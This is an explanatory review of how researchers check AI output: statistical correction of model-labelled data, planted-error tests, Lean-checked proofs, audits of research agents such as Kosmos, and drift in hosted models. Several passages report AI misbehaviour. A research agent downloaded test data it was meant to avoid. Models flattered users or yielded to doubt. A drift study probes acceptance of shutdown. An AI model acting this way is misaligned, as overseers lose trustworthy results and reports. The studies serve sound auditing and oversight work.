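Suppose 20% of posts are hostile in each of two groups of 5,000. Members of the first group often swear at each other in a friendly way, and the model wrongly marks 4% of all their posts as hostile. Members of the second use polite sarcasm, and the model misses hostile posts that make up 4% of their total. The model is 96% accurate in both groups, but it labels 24% of posts hostile in the first and 16% in the second. The usual margin of error on this eight-point difference is only 1.6 points, so the false difference looks conclusive. Having the model label more posts would shrink the margin without bringing the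 estimated difference any closer to its true value of zero.

Errors unrelated to the groups do less damage. If the model flips 15% of labels at random, a true difference of 20 points shrinks to 14. The researcher may underestimate the effect or miss it, but is unlikely to find one that does not exist.

In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated the same problem with 10,000 patient records, in which a drug raised the risk of a side effect by 1.0 on a logarithmic scale. Labels with random errors were only 85% accurate but gave the closest estimate of this effect, 0.62. Labels that were 94% accurate gave 0.37 when their errors hid side effects mainly in treated patients, and 1.43 when they hid them mainly in untreated patients.

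They then had eight open-weight models relabel the texts from two published studies. In a trial of reading lessons for 5,494 young pupils, human scores for the pupils' essays gave an effect of 0.44. The models' scores gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35, and the model that agreed best with the human scorers did not give the effect closest to 0.44. The other study found that Russian state television was more likely to mention officials alongside good economic news than bad. Labels from two of the eight models reversed this finding. Online workers wrote the original labels and may have made mistakes, but the models also disagreed with each other on a large share of the reports, so some of the models' labels must be wrong.

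### Results on newer models

The newest models in the 2025 study were Gemma 3 and Qwen3, and developers have since replaced all the models it tested with much stronger ones. The 31% figure therefore should not be applied to current models. Smaller studies of later models have found mixed results.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) tested 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models released between August 2025 and May 2026. One task was to say whether each of 100 peer reviews was written by AI. The reviews all dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so every "AI" label was almost certainly an error. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, made no errors when given the reviews one at a time, but marked 11 to 13 of them as AI-written when given them in batches of ten. The five models released from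 mid-April onwards never marked more than 2% of the reviews as AI-written. On this task, newer models made fewer errors and were less sensitive to the settings.

A second task was harder to interpret. The models read 100 pairs of food diaries and judged which day had fewer calories. The later day actually had fewer calories in about half the pairs, and the researchers counted any result of 53% or more as a false effect. But with 100 pairs, a result must reach 59% to be statistically significant, and only two combinations did, both with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

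Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers publish their full procedure in advance and then run it on the next suitable model to be released, since nobody can have tuned a prompt for it. In the diary task, 73% of the false effects disappeared with the next model, but about 69% would have disappeared if the models' answers had been coin tosses, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems. The proposal is still sensible because it stops researchers from picking a favourable prompt after seeing the results, and the typical wait for a new model was only about ten days. It does not correct errors that successive models share.

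### Correcting the estimate by hand

To correct a model's errors in a particular set of texts, the researcher can have people label a random sample of them. The principle is the same as correcting an analyser with a calibration curve, and because the sample comes from the texts under study, commutability is not a problem. Statisticians call one version *prediction-powered inference*. In the form given by *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the simplest estimate is

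corrected share = model's share + average of (hand label − model's label) in the sample

Suppose a model marks 30% of 10,000 texts as positive. People label a random 500 of them and find 45 false positives and 15 false negatives. The average correction is (15 − 45) / 500 = −6 points, so the corrected share of positive texts is 24%. The model labeled 88% of the sample correctly but overstated the share of positive texts by a quarter.

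The uncertainty has two parts, one from the sample of corrections and one from the 10,000 texts, which are themselves a sample of a larger population. Each correction is −1, 0 or 1, and their variance is 60/500 − 0.06² = 0.1164. The variance of the model's labels is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The standard error is therefore

√(0.1164/500 + 0.21/10,000) = 0.016

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times this, or about 3.1 points. Without the model, the 500 hand labels would also give 24%, but with a margin of 3.7 points. The researcher would need about 720 hand labels to match the combined estimate, so the model's labels save about 220. Without the hand labels, the researcher would have reported 30%, give or take 0.9, which is very precise and wrong.

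*Design-based supervised learning* extends the idea to regressions and comparisons between groups. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, replace each label with a corrected value:

corrected value = prediction + (hand label − prediction) / chance of hand-labelling

The second term applies only to the hand-labelled texts. In the example, each text had a 5% chance of selection, so each correction counts 20 times, once for the text itself and 19 times for similar texts that nobody checked. A false positive becomes 1 − 20 = −19 and a false negative becomes 0 + 20 = 20. The total is 3,000 − 45 × 20 + 15 × 20 = 2,400, or 24% of the texts, as before. The values are right on average, even though no single text could have a true label of −19 or 20, and the researcher can use them in an ordinary regression in place of the labels. The full method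 also trains a small statistical model on the hand labels to improve the predictions, and never uses a text's own hand label when predicting that text's label.

The correction works however biased the model is, as long as the researcher knows each text's chance of being selected for hand labeling and no text has a chance of zero. If people label only the short texts because they are quicker to read, the sample contains no information about errors on long ones. The method also assumes the hand labels are correct. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, 95% confidence intervals based on uncorrected model labels that were 90% accurate contained the true value only 40% of the time. Intervals from their method contained it about as often as they should.

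### What the correction costs

A corrected comparison needs many hand labels. If the researcher splits the example into two groups, each with 5,000 texts and 250 hand labels, the margin on the difference between them is about 6 points, and the test would detect a true difference of 5 points only about a third of the time. The uncorrected margin would be less than 2 points, so the researcher would find more real differences, along with many false ones.

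Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of combining human and model labels. Correcting for model errors cut the rate of false differences to about the expected 5% in the best case, but it raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing the two kinds of label uncorrected. On average, using 1,000 hand labels and no model led to the fewest wrong conclusions.

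Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, obtained better results from correction with newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. In three sets of 3,000 to 4,300 texts, they compared estimated differences between groups with the differences calculated from all the human labels. Design-based supervised learning made the typical error 7% to 18% smaller than using the same hand labels alone. The two studies are compatible because a modest gain in precision need not change many significance results, and the studies also used different models.

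The gain grew to between 8% and 21% when the researchers kept the model's stated probability for each category instead of only its top choice. A text marked "opinion" at 55% is more likely to need correcting than one marked at 95%, and the statistical model can use the hand labels to estimate how much more likely. The stated probabilities do not have to be well calibrated for this to work.

Correction sometimes made the estimate worse. For reports of protests, the estimate from Claude Sonnet 5's uncorrected labels had a typical error of 3.5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 after correction and 5.2 for 450 hand labels alone. The model's bias was smaller than the chance variation added by the hand-labelled sample. For hateful comments, correction reduced the same model's error from 5.5 points to 4.8. A researcher with a new set of texts has to label some by hand to find out which case applies,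 and the uncorrected estimate has no valid margin of error.

With a poor model, the simple correction can also be less precise than an estimate from the hand labels alone. If the model in the worked example were wrong on 25% of texts instead of 12%, with the same net bias, the margin would be 4.4 points, compared with 3.7 from hand labels alone. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) warns of this, particularly when the model does well on some kinds of text and badly on others. One remedy is to give the model's labels a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise the uncertainty. At a weight of 0, the estimate uses only the hand labels.

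### When the hand labels are wrong

A correction moves the estimate towards the hand labels, whether or not they are right. Suppose 30% of the texts are truly positive, as the model estimated, but tired labellers miss one positive in five. They would find 24%, and the correction would make the model's accurate estimate wrong, with a margin of error that excludes the true share. The same thing happens when a laboratory calibrates an analyser with a mislabelled standard. Random labelling errors can also bias the estimate. If labellers flip one label in ten at random, a true share of 24% comes out at about 29%, because there are more negatives to flip than positives.

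Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, add a second check. Two people label the random sample, and an expert decides the correct label for a random part of it. The expert can look mainly at texts on which the two disagree, but must also see some on which they agree, since both may have made the same mistake. The expert's labels correct the ordinary hand labels, which then correct the model's. In simulations and a test on Wikipedia comments, the typical error was 10% to 17% smaller than when the researchers used the expert's labels and ignored the others. The method works only if the ordinary labels contain useful information, and it treats the expert's judgment as the standard without checking it.

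For some texts, no expert can supply a right answer. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) points out that a text may not contain the information a definition requires. If the definition of hate speech requires intent to harm, a one-line post may not show whether its writer had that intent. Adding labellers cannot fix this, so the researcher has to change the definition or allow "cannot tell" as a label.

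### Testing a model with known errors

Scientists also ask models to judge single results. With no large set of texts to sample from, they can test the model beforehand on cases with known answers. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) describes a protocol that uses a verified laboratory result and copies of it that each contain one planted error.

The verified result came from a student experiment that produced 2.20 g of adipic acid from 2.75 ml of cyclohexene, about 55.5% of the theoretical maximum. Lavinda, a chemist, asked ChatGPT to calculate the yield and evaluate the result. She then wrote "Are you sure?" and said that a teaching assistant had found something wrong, without saying what. Finally, she asked for a line-by-line check. She used a separate conversation for each version of the result.

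| Planted error | First reply | After the challenge |
|---|---|---|
| More product than the reaction could yield | Caught | Caught |
| Melting point about 18 °C too low for a "pure" product | Caught | Caught |
| Infrared signal assigned to the wrong chemical bond | Caught | Caught |
| Far too little hydrogen peroxide for the reaction | Missed | Caught |
| 2.75 litres of cyclohexene instead of 2.75 ml | Missed | Caught |

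The model caught three of the five errors at first and all five once challenged. The line-by-line check found nothing further. In the last case, the model first missed that a quantity was a thousand times too large, calculated a plausible yield of 51.2% by assuming that the peroxide ran out first, and praised the product's purity. After the challenge, it identified the unit error but kept the 51.2%, although the corrected quantities give 55.5%. A user who saw that the model had found the error might well have trusted the new calculation.

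The pilot shows that a model can overlook an error under an ordinary request and find it when the user expresses doubt, but not how often this happens. Lavinda ran each case once, on one experiment, using the free version of ChatGPT in July 2026 without knowing which model it used, and she scored the replies herself. A model that catches 55% of such errors would catch five out of five about one time in 20. Some of the copies also differed from the original in more than the planted error. The challenge combined a request to look again with an appeal to authority, so either could have prompted the better replies.

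The test includes a verified result because a model that finds fault whenever a user sounds worried would also catch all five errors. When challenged about the verified result, the model said the teaching assistant might be right, as it did in every conversation. It kept the correct yield but asked for more data, and later called the melting point "almost too good". The request was reasonable, but the remark was not, since a product obtained in modest yield can still be pure.

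Most results that scientists check are sound, so a language model that checks them can easily raise more false alarms than real ones, as happens in screening for a rare disease. A laboratory that tested the model only on planted errors would not discover this. It would also need to test the model on sound results, and the model would have to accept 59 different ones in a row to give 95% confidence that its false alarm rate is below 5%.

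## Checking research done by AI agents

A person can check a label by reading one text, but an AI agent may return a whole study with its own analysis and conclusions. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that takes a dataset and a research goal, works for up to 12 hours and then writes reports on its findings. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. The researchers assume that a human expert would need 15 minutes per paper, so the reading alone would take 375 hours.

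Nobody knows the correct answer to a new research question, so the user can't compare the agent's answer with it and has to check the work itself. Some checks depend on the agent more than others.

| Check | What it adds to the agent's own work | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | A separate program tests every step | The formal statement may not say what the user meant |
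| New experiment | Data the agent has not used | The experiment may not separate rival explanations |
| Rerun of the analysis | A second calculation | The data, and any mistake in code the user reuses |
| Reading the report | The reader's own knowledge | Anything the report leaves out or misstates |

A check near the top of the table is more likely to catch an error, so it raises *d* in the rule for deciding when to check. For many claims, though, no such check exists or it would take too much time or money.

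### Computer-checked proof

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of an argument. The classification of finite simple groups shows how much can now be checked this way. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same as before, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists every finite simple group: several infinite families and 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians published the original proof in more than 500 articles, totaling roughly 15,000 pages.

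According to *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), staff at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof of the Enormous Theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The work took 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines. Reading them at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about four years.

Nobody has to read all the agents' proofs, because Lean has a *kernel*, a program that checks whether each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. Authors usually skip obvious steps, but Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that Lean requires every one. The agents' explanations and confidence do not affect the kernel's check. The kernel rejects faulty proofs, so an unreliable agent wastes time but does not make the finished theorem less certain.

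The work also exposed faults in the published proof. Most were minor, such as typographical errors and missing conditions, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy places where the agents' proof had to depart from the published one. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues (*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*) found a problem in a published argument for the theorem and proved it another way.

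The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Suppose the definition of "finite simple group" contained an error that made it impossible for any group to satisfy. The statement "every finite simple group is on this list" would then be true of any list, and the kernel would accept a proof of it. A less obvious error might define one of the 26 exceptions so loosely that other groups also fitted, making the theorem weaker than intended. People therefore have to read the final statement and the definitions it depends on, and confirm that the agents added no axioms of their own. This takes expertise, but far less reading than checking the proof.

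They do not have to compare every intermediate result with its published source. The kernel checks the version the agent wrote, so a final theorem that passes still follows even if the agent mistranslated an intermediate result. Faithful translation matters when the aim is to check whether the published proof was right. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes a Tsinghua University team that had formalised four theorems from the classification by August 2026. The team names faithfulness to the source as one of its main difficulties. Two classic texts had conflicting definitions, and the team's software stops and requests human input when a passage is in doubt.

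### New experiments

The most independent way to check a claim about the world is to collect data that the agent has not used, under conditions where the data would contradict the claim if it were wrong. A claim that a gene affects how cells respond to radiation, for example, has to be tested with data because no proof can establish it.

Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, shows why the conditions matter. Coding agents had to find a way to tell muons from electrons by when the particles' light reached a simulated detector in ice. In the most open version of the task, three of five agents calculated the share of light that arrived in the first fifth or quarter of each event. When the particles passed 10 metres from the detector, this share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents' explanation was that electrons produce a sharper first burst.

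The difference between muons and electrons was real, but the explanation was backwards: 37% of the muons' light arrived in the first nanosecond, compared with 17% of the electrons'. Electron events contain more light, so a few late arrivals lengthen the event, and most of its light then falls in the first quarter of its duration. At 25 metres, the agents' measure was 0.51 for both particles. A user who checked the result only at 10 metres would have accepted a method that stops working farther away.

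In seven of 28 attempts, Eulig found a result that looked right but had a wrong explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 produced four of these in 20 attempts, and two other models together produced three in eight. Repeating the measurement under different conditions showed that some of the explanations were too general. Recalculating with a measure already known to work revealed the other errors, but a scientist with a new question has no such measure. All 28 attempts were at one physics problem, so the rate may be very different for other problems. New data are also much easier to get in a simulation than in a laboratory.

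An agent can propose the follow-up experiment itself, but current models are weak at this. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) contains 52 tasks, built mostly from the records of real laboratories. The model under test designs experiments, and a second AI agent supplies the readings, either from the records or from programs fitted to them. The model is scored on how well its final report matches what the laboratory later found. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 45.0 out of 100.

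A report that missed any core point scored zero, so that score does not mean 45% of its conclusions were right. The experts' recorded steps scored 97.8, but this is not a fair human comparison because the researchers built the tasks around those steps. The kind of mistake is more informative than the score. Claude Opus 5.5's most common wrong decision was to accept an explanation without a test that could distinguish it from rival explanations. Before counting an agent's own experiment as confirmation, a user should ask what result would have counted against the claim.

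### Rerunning the analysis

Repeating the calculation on the same data usually takes less work than collecting new data. Rerunning the agent's code shows whether it produced the numbers in the report. Writing a new analysis takes longer but can also expose a mistake in the agent's code.

Mitchener and colleagues, who built Kosmos, used the more demanding approach. They asked experts to judge 102 statements from three Kosmos reports by doing their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they give.

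| Type of statement | Accurate | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Interpretation statements combine results from the data and the literature. There were only 19 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%, but it is probably lower than the rate for data analysis. The developers also chose the three reports. The models behind Kosmos date from 2025 or earlier, so a current agent may well do better.

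Even at the higher rates, users have a lot to check. If a conclusion depends on four separate analysis statements, each with an 85.5% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is only about 53%.

Kosmos took an interpretation too far in one of its successes. Given measurements from the brains of cooled mice, it found nearly the same changes as the human researchers. It concluded that the brain was recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA rather than making more of them from scratch. But the data showed only how much of each substance was present at one moment, and settling that question requires measuring how fast the substances form. Rerunning the code would not reveal the problem, because it would give the same numbers.

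In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) audited three Kosmos hypotheses in radiation biology. They rebuilt each analysis and tested whether randomly chosen genes would have done as well.

The first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA repair genes would respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage. Across four cell lines the correlation was −0.40, in the wrong direction, and 76% of random gene sets had a correlation at least that strong. The audit's verdict was "false", but "unsupported" would be fairer, because four cell lines are too few to settle the question. Four items can be ranked in 24 ways, so even a perfect match or a perfect reversal would occur by chance 8% of the time.

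The second hypothesis was that the activity of two genes would predict how breast cancer cells respond. One, OGT, predicted this no better than a typical random gene. The other, CDO1, had a correlation of 0.70, which only 0.39% of random genes matched. The third hypothesis was that 12 genes could predict the return of prostate cancer. These genes ranked patients' risk better than 98% of random gene sets did, but 37% of random sets had at least as large an effect on risk, so the result was judged uncertain in the audit.

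CDO1 was the clear success, but the audit tested it on the same 16 cell lines that Kosmos had analysed. If Kosmos found the gene by searching those data, the search would have selected for a strong correlation. Of the 10,000 random genes, 39 correlated as strongly. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that new data would be a better test. Their audit can identify claims that do no better than chance, but a claim that passes still needs to be tested in an experiment.

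*Computational reproducibility* means recomputing a study's published numbers from its data and code. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) reports an experiment on whether AI helps with this. The researchers randomly assigned 288 social scientists to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce published results, find coding errors and suggest further tests. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead with minimal human oversight.

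In one study, teams without AI reproduced 94% of results, AI-assisted teams 91% and AI-led teams 37%. The AI-led teams also took longer and found fewer errors. An earlier version of the study circulated in January 2025, so the ChatGPT models it used date from 2024 or before. The 37% therefore can't be used to judge current agents, which can often complete long programming tasks alone.

Teams assisted by ChatGPT and teams without AI reproduced results about equally often, but the teams without AI found significantly more major coding errors. Reproducing a number is a weak test, because faulty code gives the same wrong number every time. Automation bias could explain the difference if some assisted teams accepted ChatGPT's account of the code instead of reading the code closely, but the experiment did not establish the cause. A stronger assistant might find errors that people miss.

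### An AI auditor

Rerunning the final code does not show how the agent arrived at it. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a research agent, described in *DiscoveryAgent*. In one run, while developing a model of protein mutations, the agent downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid. Anyone who reran the model would have got the same score and seen no sign that the agent had had access to the answers. The researchers traced the download because their system saves every request, result and version of the code, and a separate AI, the *audit agent*, can search this record. They returned to the last state before the problem, tightened the restrictions and reran the rest.

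They then tested whether an audit agent helps people find errors. They planted errors in a paper about one of the research agent's runs, so that the paper misrepresented the code or the records. Eight reviewers each had an hour to find the errors. Four had the paper and the code. The other four also had the saved records and an audit agent, which could search the material but not rerun the research.

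| | Paper and code | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Findings per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The paper describes this as a 14-fold improvement, but that figure depends on a single error found by one person in the first group. If that group had found one more error, the improvement would have been sevenfold. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but a sample of eight people is too small to estimate its size reliably. The second group also had the saved records, so some of the gain may have come from those rather than the AI, although few people could search such records by hand in an hour.

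The findings that matched no planted error, 20 in the first group and 19 in the second, are harder to interpret. Some may be real errors, and others may be false alarms that would waste a researcher's time.

In an automated test, an audit agent examined 50 claims about a star-classification project, 25 of which the researchers had altered to make the results look better. The agent was scored with *F1*, which combines the share of altered claims it caught with the share of the claims it flagged that had been altered. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, it scored 0.965 with the full record, about the same as catching 24 of the 25 with one false alarm, and 0.268 with only the written report. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67. Since a capable model could tell very little from the report alone, human readers have reason to be modest about what they can tell from one.

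The organisation of the record mattered too. Auditors did worse on the records of two other agents, including Kosmos. In one case, the researchers had removed a warning that an agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the reuse because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

An audit agent is as opaque as the agent it audits, but the user does not have to accept its opinion, because it can point to a line of code or an entry in the record that a person can read. Without such evidence, a second model's opinion would seem to be just another conclusion the user cannot check. One reviewer asked for an audit of the methods, which found that the numerical precision stated in the paper did not match the code. Finding that mismatch by hand could have taken hours, but confirming it only required looking at both places. When another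 reviewer disputed one of the audit agent's accusations by pointing to a figure in the paper, the agent withdrew the accusation.

Opening the evidence is a good way to check the errors an auditor reports, but it does not cover the ones it misses. When the auditor finds nothing wrong, the user has no evidence to open, and a user who takes this as approval risks an omission error. The user can also ask for the evidence behind claims that passed, and check a random sample of them. An auditor that withdraws findings under pressure may also withdraw a correct one when the user wrongly disputes it.

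The agent and the model auditing it may also share misunderstandings. Suppose the agent makes 100 errors and the auditor catches 80% of those it does not share. If the auditor shares none, 20 remain. If it shares the misunderstanding behind 30 of them and misses all 30, 44 remain. An auditor from a different developer may share fewer mistakes with the agent, but models trained on similar material will probably still share some.

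Planted errors are a poor guide to this risk, because people chose them and they make the paper disagree with the record. An agent's own mistake can appear consistently in the code, the record and the paper. DiscoveryAgent once grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, so it treated all genes beginning with "CD" as related. A later audit found this, but recognising it as a mistake takes some knowledge of biology. Queen and colleagues therefore say their automated test measures how well auditors detect errors in research records, not whether the science is correct.

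### How researchers check in practice

Most researchers have no such record or auditor. Two studies published in 2026 asked researchers to think aloud while checking AI output in their usual work. Both involved chatbots and literature tools, whose answers are much shorter than an agent's report.

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, observed 16 researchers, most of them using ChatGPT-4o. The participants sensibly weighed the effort of a check against the importance of the information, but they often checked an answer because it clashed with something they already knew. Researchers new to a topic had less knowledge that an answer could contradict, and they often checked nothing, although they were the least able to recognise a mistake. One participant found that a quotation was accurate and then did not check the next two.

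Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for their own work. This avoids wasted effort on material they never use, but an unchecked answer can influence their thinking in the meantime, and they may never get round to checking it.

Some of the checks participants did make were weak. Chatbots often restated the question and then listed sources with suitable titles, which made the whole answer look relevant. Participants discovered that some of the papers did not support the claim only when they opened them. One researcher asked a chatbot for sources three times and received invented references in correct academic format. Asking a tool to support its own answer provides little independent checking unless the user then opens the sources it cites.

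*How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (Gautam, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar habits among 15 researchers, who mainly used two literature tools. Seven said the tools sounded equally confident whether or not a clear answer existed, which made it hard to tell where to look more closely. Participants often relied on familiar authors, citation counts and well-known journals. These are reasonable signs of a paper's quality, but they do not show whether the AI has summarised it correctly. One participant had received real citations that were unrelated to the subject.

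Eight participants checked names, dates and references by hand, sometimes repeatedly, but they would have learned more by reading the relevant passage once. Ten participants limited AI to low-stakes tasks, which reduces the loss from each error but doesn't make errors less frequent.

Both samples were small and consisted mostly of doctoral students. Visani Scozzi and colleagues also point out that thinking aloud doesn't capture most quick decisions not to check, so researchers probably skip more checks than the observers recorded. Newer models may invent fewer references, but that could make people check even less.

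### Judging which research is worth doing

An analysis can pass all these checks and still answer a question that was not worth asking. Somebody has to choose a project before an agent starts work, when there is no proof, experiment or code to check.

AI models do well when they have a fixed problem and a way to measure success. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared how much computing power models and human experts needed to reach the same score on eight AI research problems. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed ways to reduce ten known faults in language models, such as deception, and their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers. In both studies, the agents could run an experiment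 and learn from the result.

Choosing a research question seems to be harder for AI agents than designing a study. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared the output of AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models' judgments of research proposals match those of experts. Experienced AI safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers' preferences were strong, then asked models which proposal in each pair was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human experts.

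The answers counted as correct are experts' preferences. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research, so a model that disagreed with the experts could occasionally have been right. But a user who wants a substitute for expert judgment would get a poor one, because random guessing would score between 40% and 60% on 92 pairs about 95% of the time.

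## Which conditions of trust in instruments AI models meet

Laboratory staff rely on an analyser because it has given the right values for known samples, though few staff could explain its optics. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended this kind of reliance for computer simulations, which are too long for anyone to check step by step. Their view, *computational reliabilism*, builds on Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands the process. On this view, a scientist can be justified in believing a reliable simulation's result without following the calculation.

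The scientist still needs evidence that the program is reliable. Durán and Formanek name four sources, none of which requires anyone to follow a particular run: tests that the program solves its equations correctly and matches the world, checks that its results hold when the assumptions change, the record of earlier successes and failures, and expert judgment.

If a tool gets 300 test cases right in a row, a scientist can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. Relying on its next answer assumes that the tool has not changed, that the test cases resemble real ones, that the new case is within the range where the tool works, and that the tool behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Science also needs someone to be accountable for the tool, because most people who use a result cannot repeat the tests.

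The table applies these conditions to an image classifier, such as software that scores mammograms; to AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures; and to a general language model that a company runs on its own servers.

| Condition | Image classifier | AlphaFold | Hosted language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool tested is the tool used | Yes, until the next update | Yes, if the laboratory keeps a copy | Often uncertain |
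| Test cases resemble real ones | After a local test | For proteins like those already solved | Only if users test it on their own work |
| Users know the range of valid use | Partly | Partly | Hardly at all |
| It behaves the same when tested | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Someone answers for it | The maker and the hospital | The developers and the biologist | Divided between people who may never meet |

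### Models that change under the same name

A hospital that installs a particular version of an image classifier can test that version and test again after an update. AlphaFold 2 is even easier to keep fixed because Google DeepMind published the code and the trained network, so a laboratory can keep a copy and rerun an old prediction years later.

A company that hosts a language model can change the model without changing its name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of harmful behaviour in chatbot conversations, compared two tests of ChatGPT-5 through its programming interface. In August, soon after the model's launch, undesirable behaviours such as flattery outweighed desirable ones such as pushback by roughly ten to one. In October, desirable behaviours outweighed undesirable ones by about as much. Different teams ran the two tests, so a difference in method could explain the reversal.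 But an older model, ChatGPT-4o, scored about the same both times, which makes a real change in ChatGPT-5 much more likely.

To recognise a change in a model, users need to know how much its answers vary when it hasn't changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which found large changes on several tasks. When the researchers asked the same version again, its answers differed at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. If 5% of a model's answers differ from last month's, that alone may not indicate that the model has changed.

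Kaplan treats this as an instrument calibration problem. The procedure first compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and then measures models with a known amount of change. To create that change, Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. An AI judge then rated the models' answers to questions such as whether they would accept being shut down. The method could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points.

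Llama 3.1 8B shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice rose. Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers, seemed unaffected until the share reached 90%. When Kaplan switched off its reasoning, it shifted steadily too. A laboratory that tests a model with reasoning on and then turns reasoning off to save money is in effect using a different tool. The experiment covered only two small models with deliberately induced changes, so it does not show how often companies' own updates have such effects.

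The problem extends beyond language models. According to ThePrint, Ivan Jarić of the University of Paris-Saclay and an international team describe it in *The black-box future of ecology and conservation*, published in BioScience in August. The University of Exeter's *Scientists increasingly depend on ‘black-box’ tools they cannot control or fully understand* summarises their examples. Some wildlife trackers give researchers only processed locations and withhold the raw data. Search engines and social media, which ecologists use to study where species live and how people treat them, run on hidden algorithms and change their policies. A rise in online sightings of a bird could therefore reflect a change in the search engine rather than in the number of birds.

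Jarić and colleagues recommend using open-source tools where possible, testing commercial tools on open data, comparing several methods, and carefully recording versions and settings. Knowing the version helps readers interpret a study, but it does not let them repeat it once the company has withdrawn that model. A research group that expects to need the same model for years can choose one it can download. If it prefers a hosted model, it can rerun a fixed set of questions with known answers before each batch of work.

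### How far test results carry over

A mercury thermometer that reads correctly at 0, 50 and 100 °C will very probably read correctly at 70 °C, because the mercury follows the same physical law across that range. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that there is no comparable basis for inferring that a deep learning model that is accurate on tested cases will be accurate on untested ones.

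Duede distinguishes two grounds for relying on instruments. A thermometer or Geiger counter depends on a physical process that connects it to what it measures, and its users need not understand that process. Seventeenth-century astronomers could not explain how their lenses magnified, but they could test where a telescope worked. A simulation depends on equations and methods of calculation that scientists can justify, even though nobody can follow the whole run. A neural network has neither kind of support. Relying on it means relying on the function it has learned, and nobody knows what general rules, if any, that function follows.

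In Duede's view, good scores on unseen test data do not close this gap. Several networks can do equally well on the same test and behave very differently in use. Real data can also contain many kinds of rare case. Suppose there are 1,000 rare kinds, each making up one case in 10,000. Together they account for 10% of the work, but a random test of 1,000 cases would include only about 95 of the kinds. The test would still give a fair estimate of the overall error rate for future cases from the same source, but it could not show which of the other 905 kinds the model gets wrong, or what would happen if some of them became common.

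Duede argues that scientists also cannot rely on AI as they rely on an expert, because an expert's reliability depends on having good reasons for a claim. Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, though philosophers have yet to work out on what grounds. In Duede's view, opacity does not matter where someone can verify the output independently.

Duede's argument is a strong objection to relying on a single benchmark score. It is weaker against the practices around a good instrument, because a department that tests locally and keeps monitoring does not assume that an old result still holds. It is also weaker against computational reliabilism, which requires more than a record of correct answers. But the argument shows why local testing and monitoring take more work for AI. Users have no physical law from which to infer how a model performs between tested points,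 so they have to test each part of the range separately.

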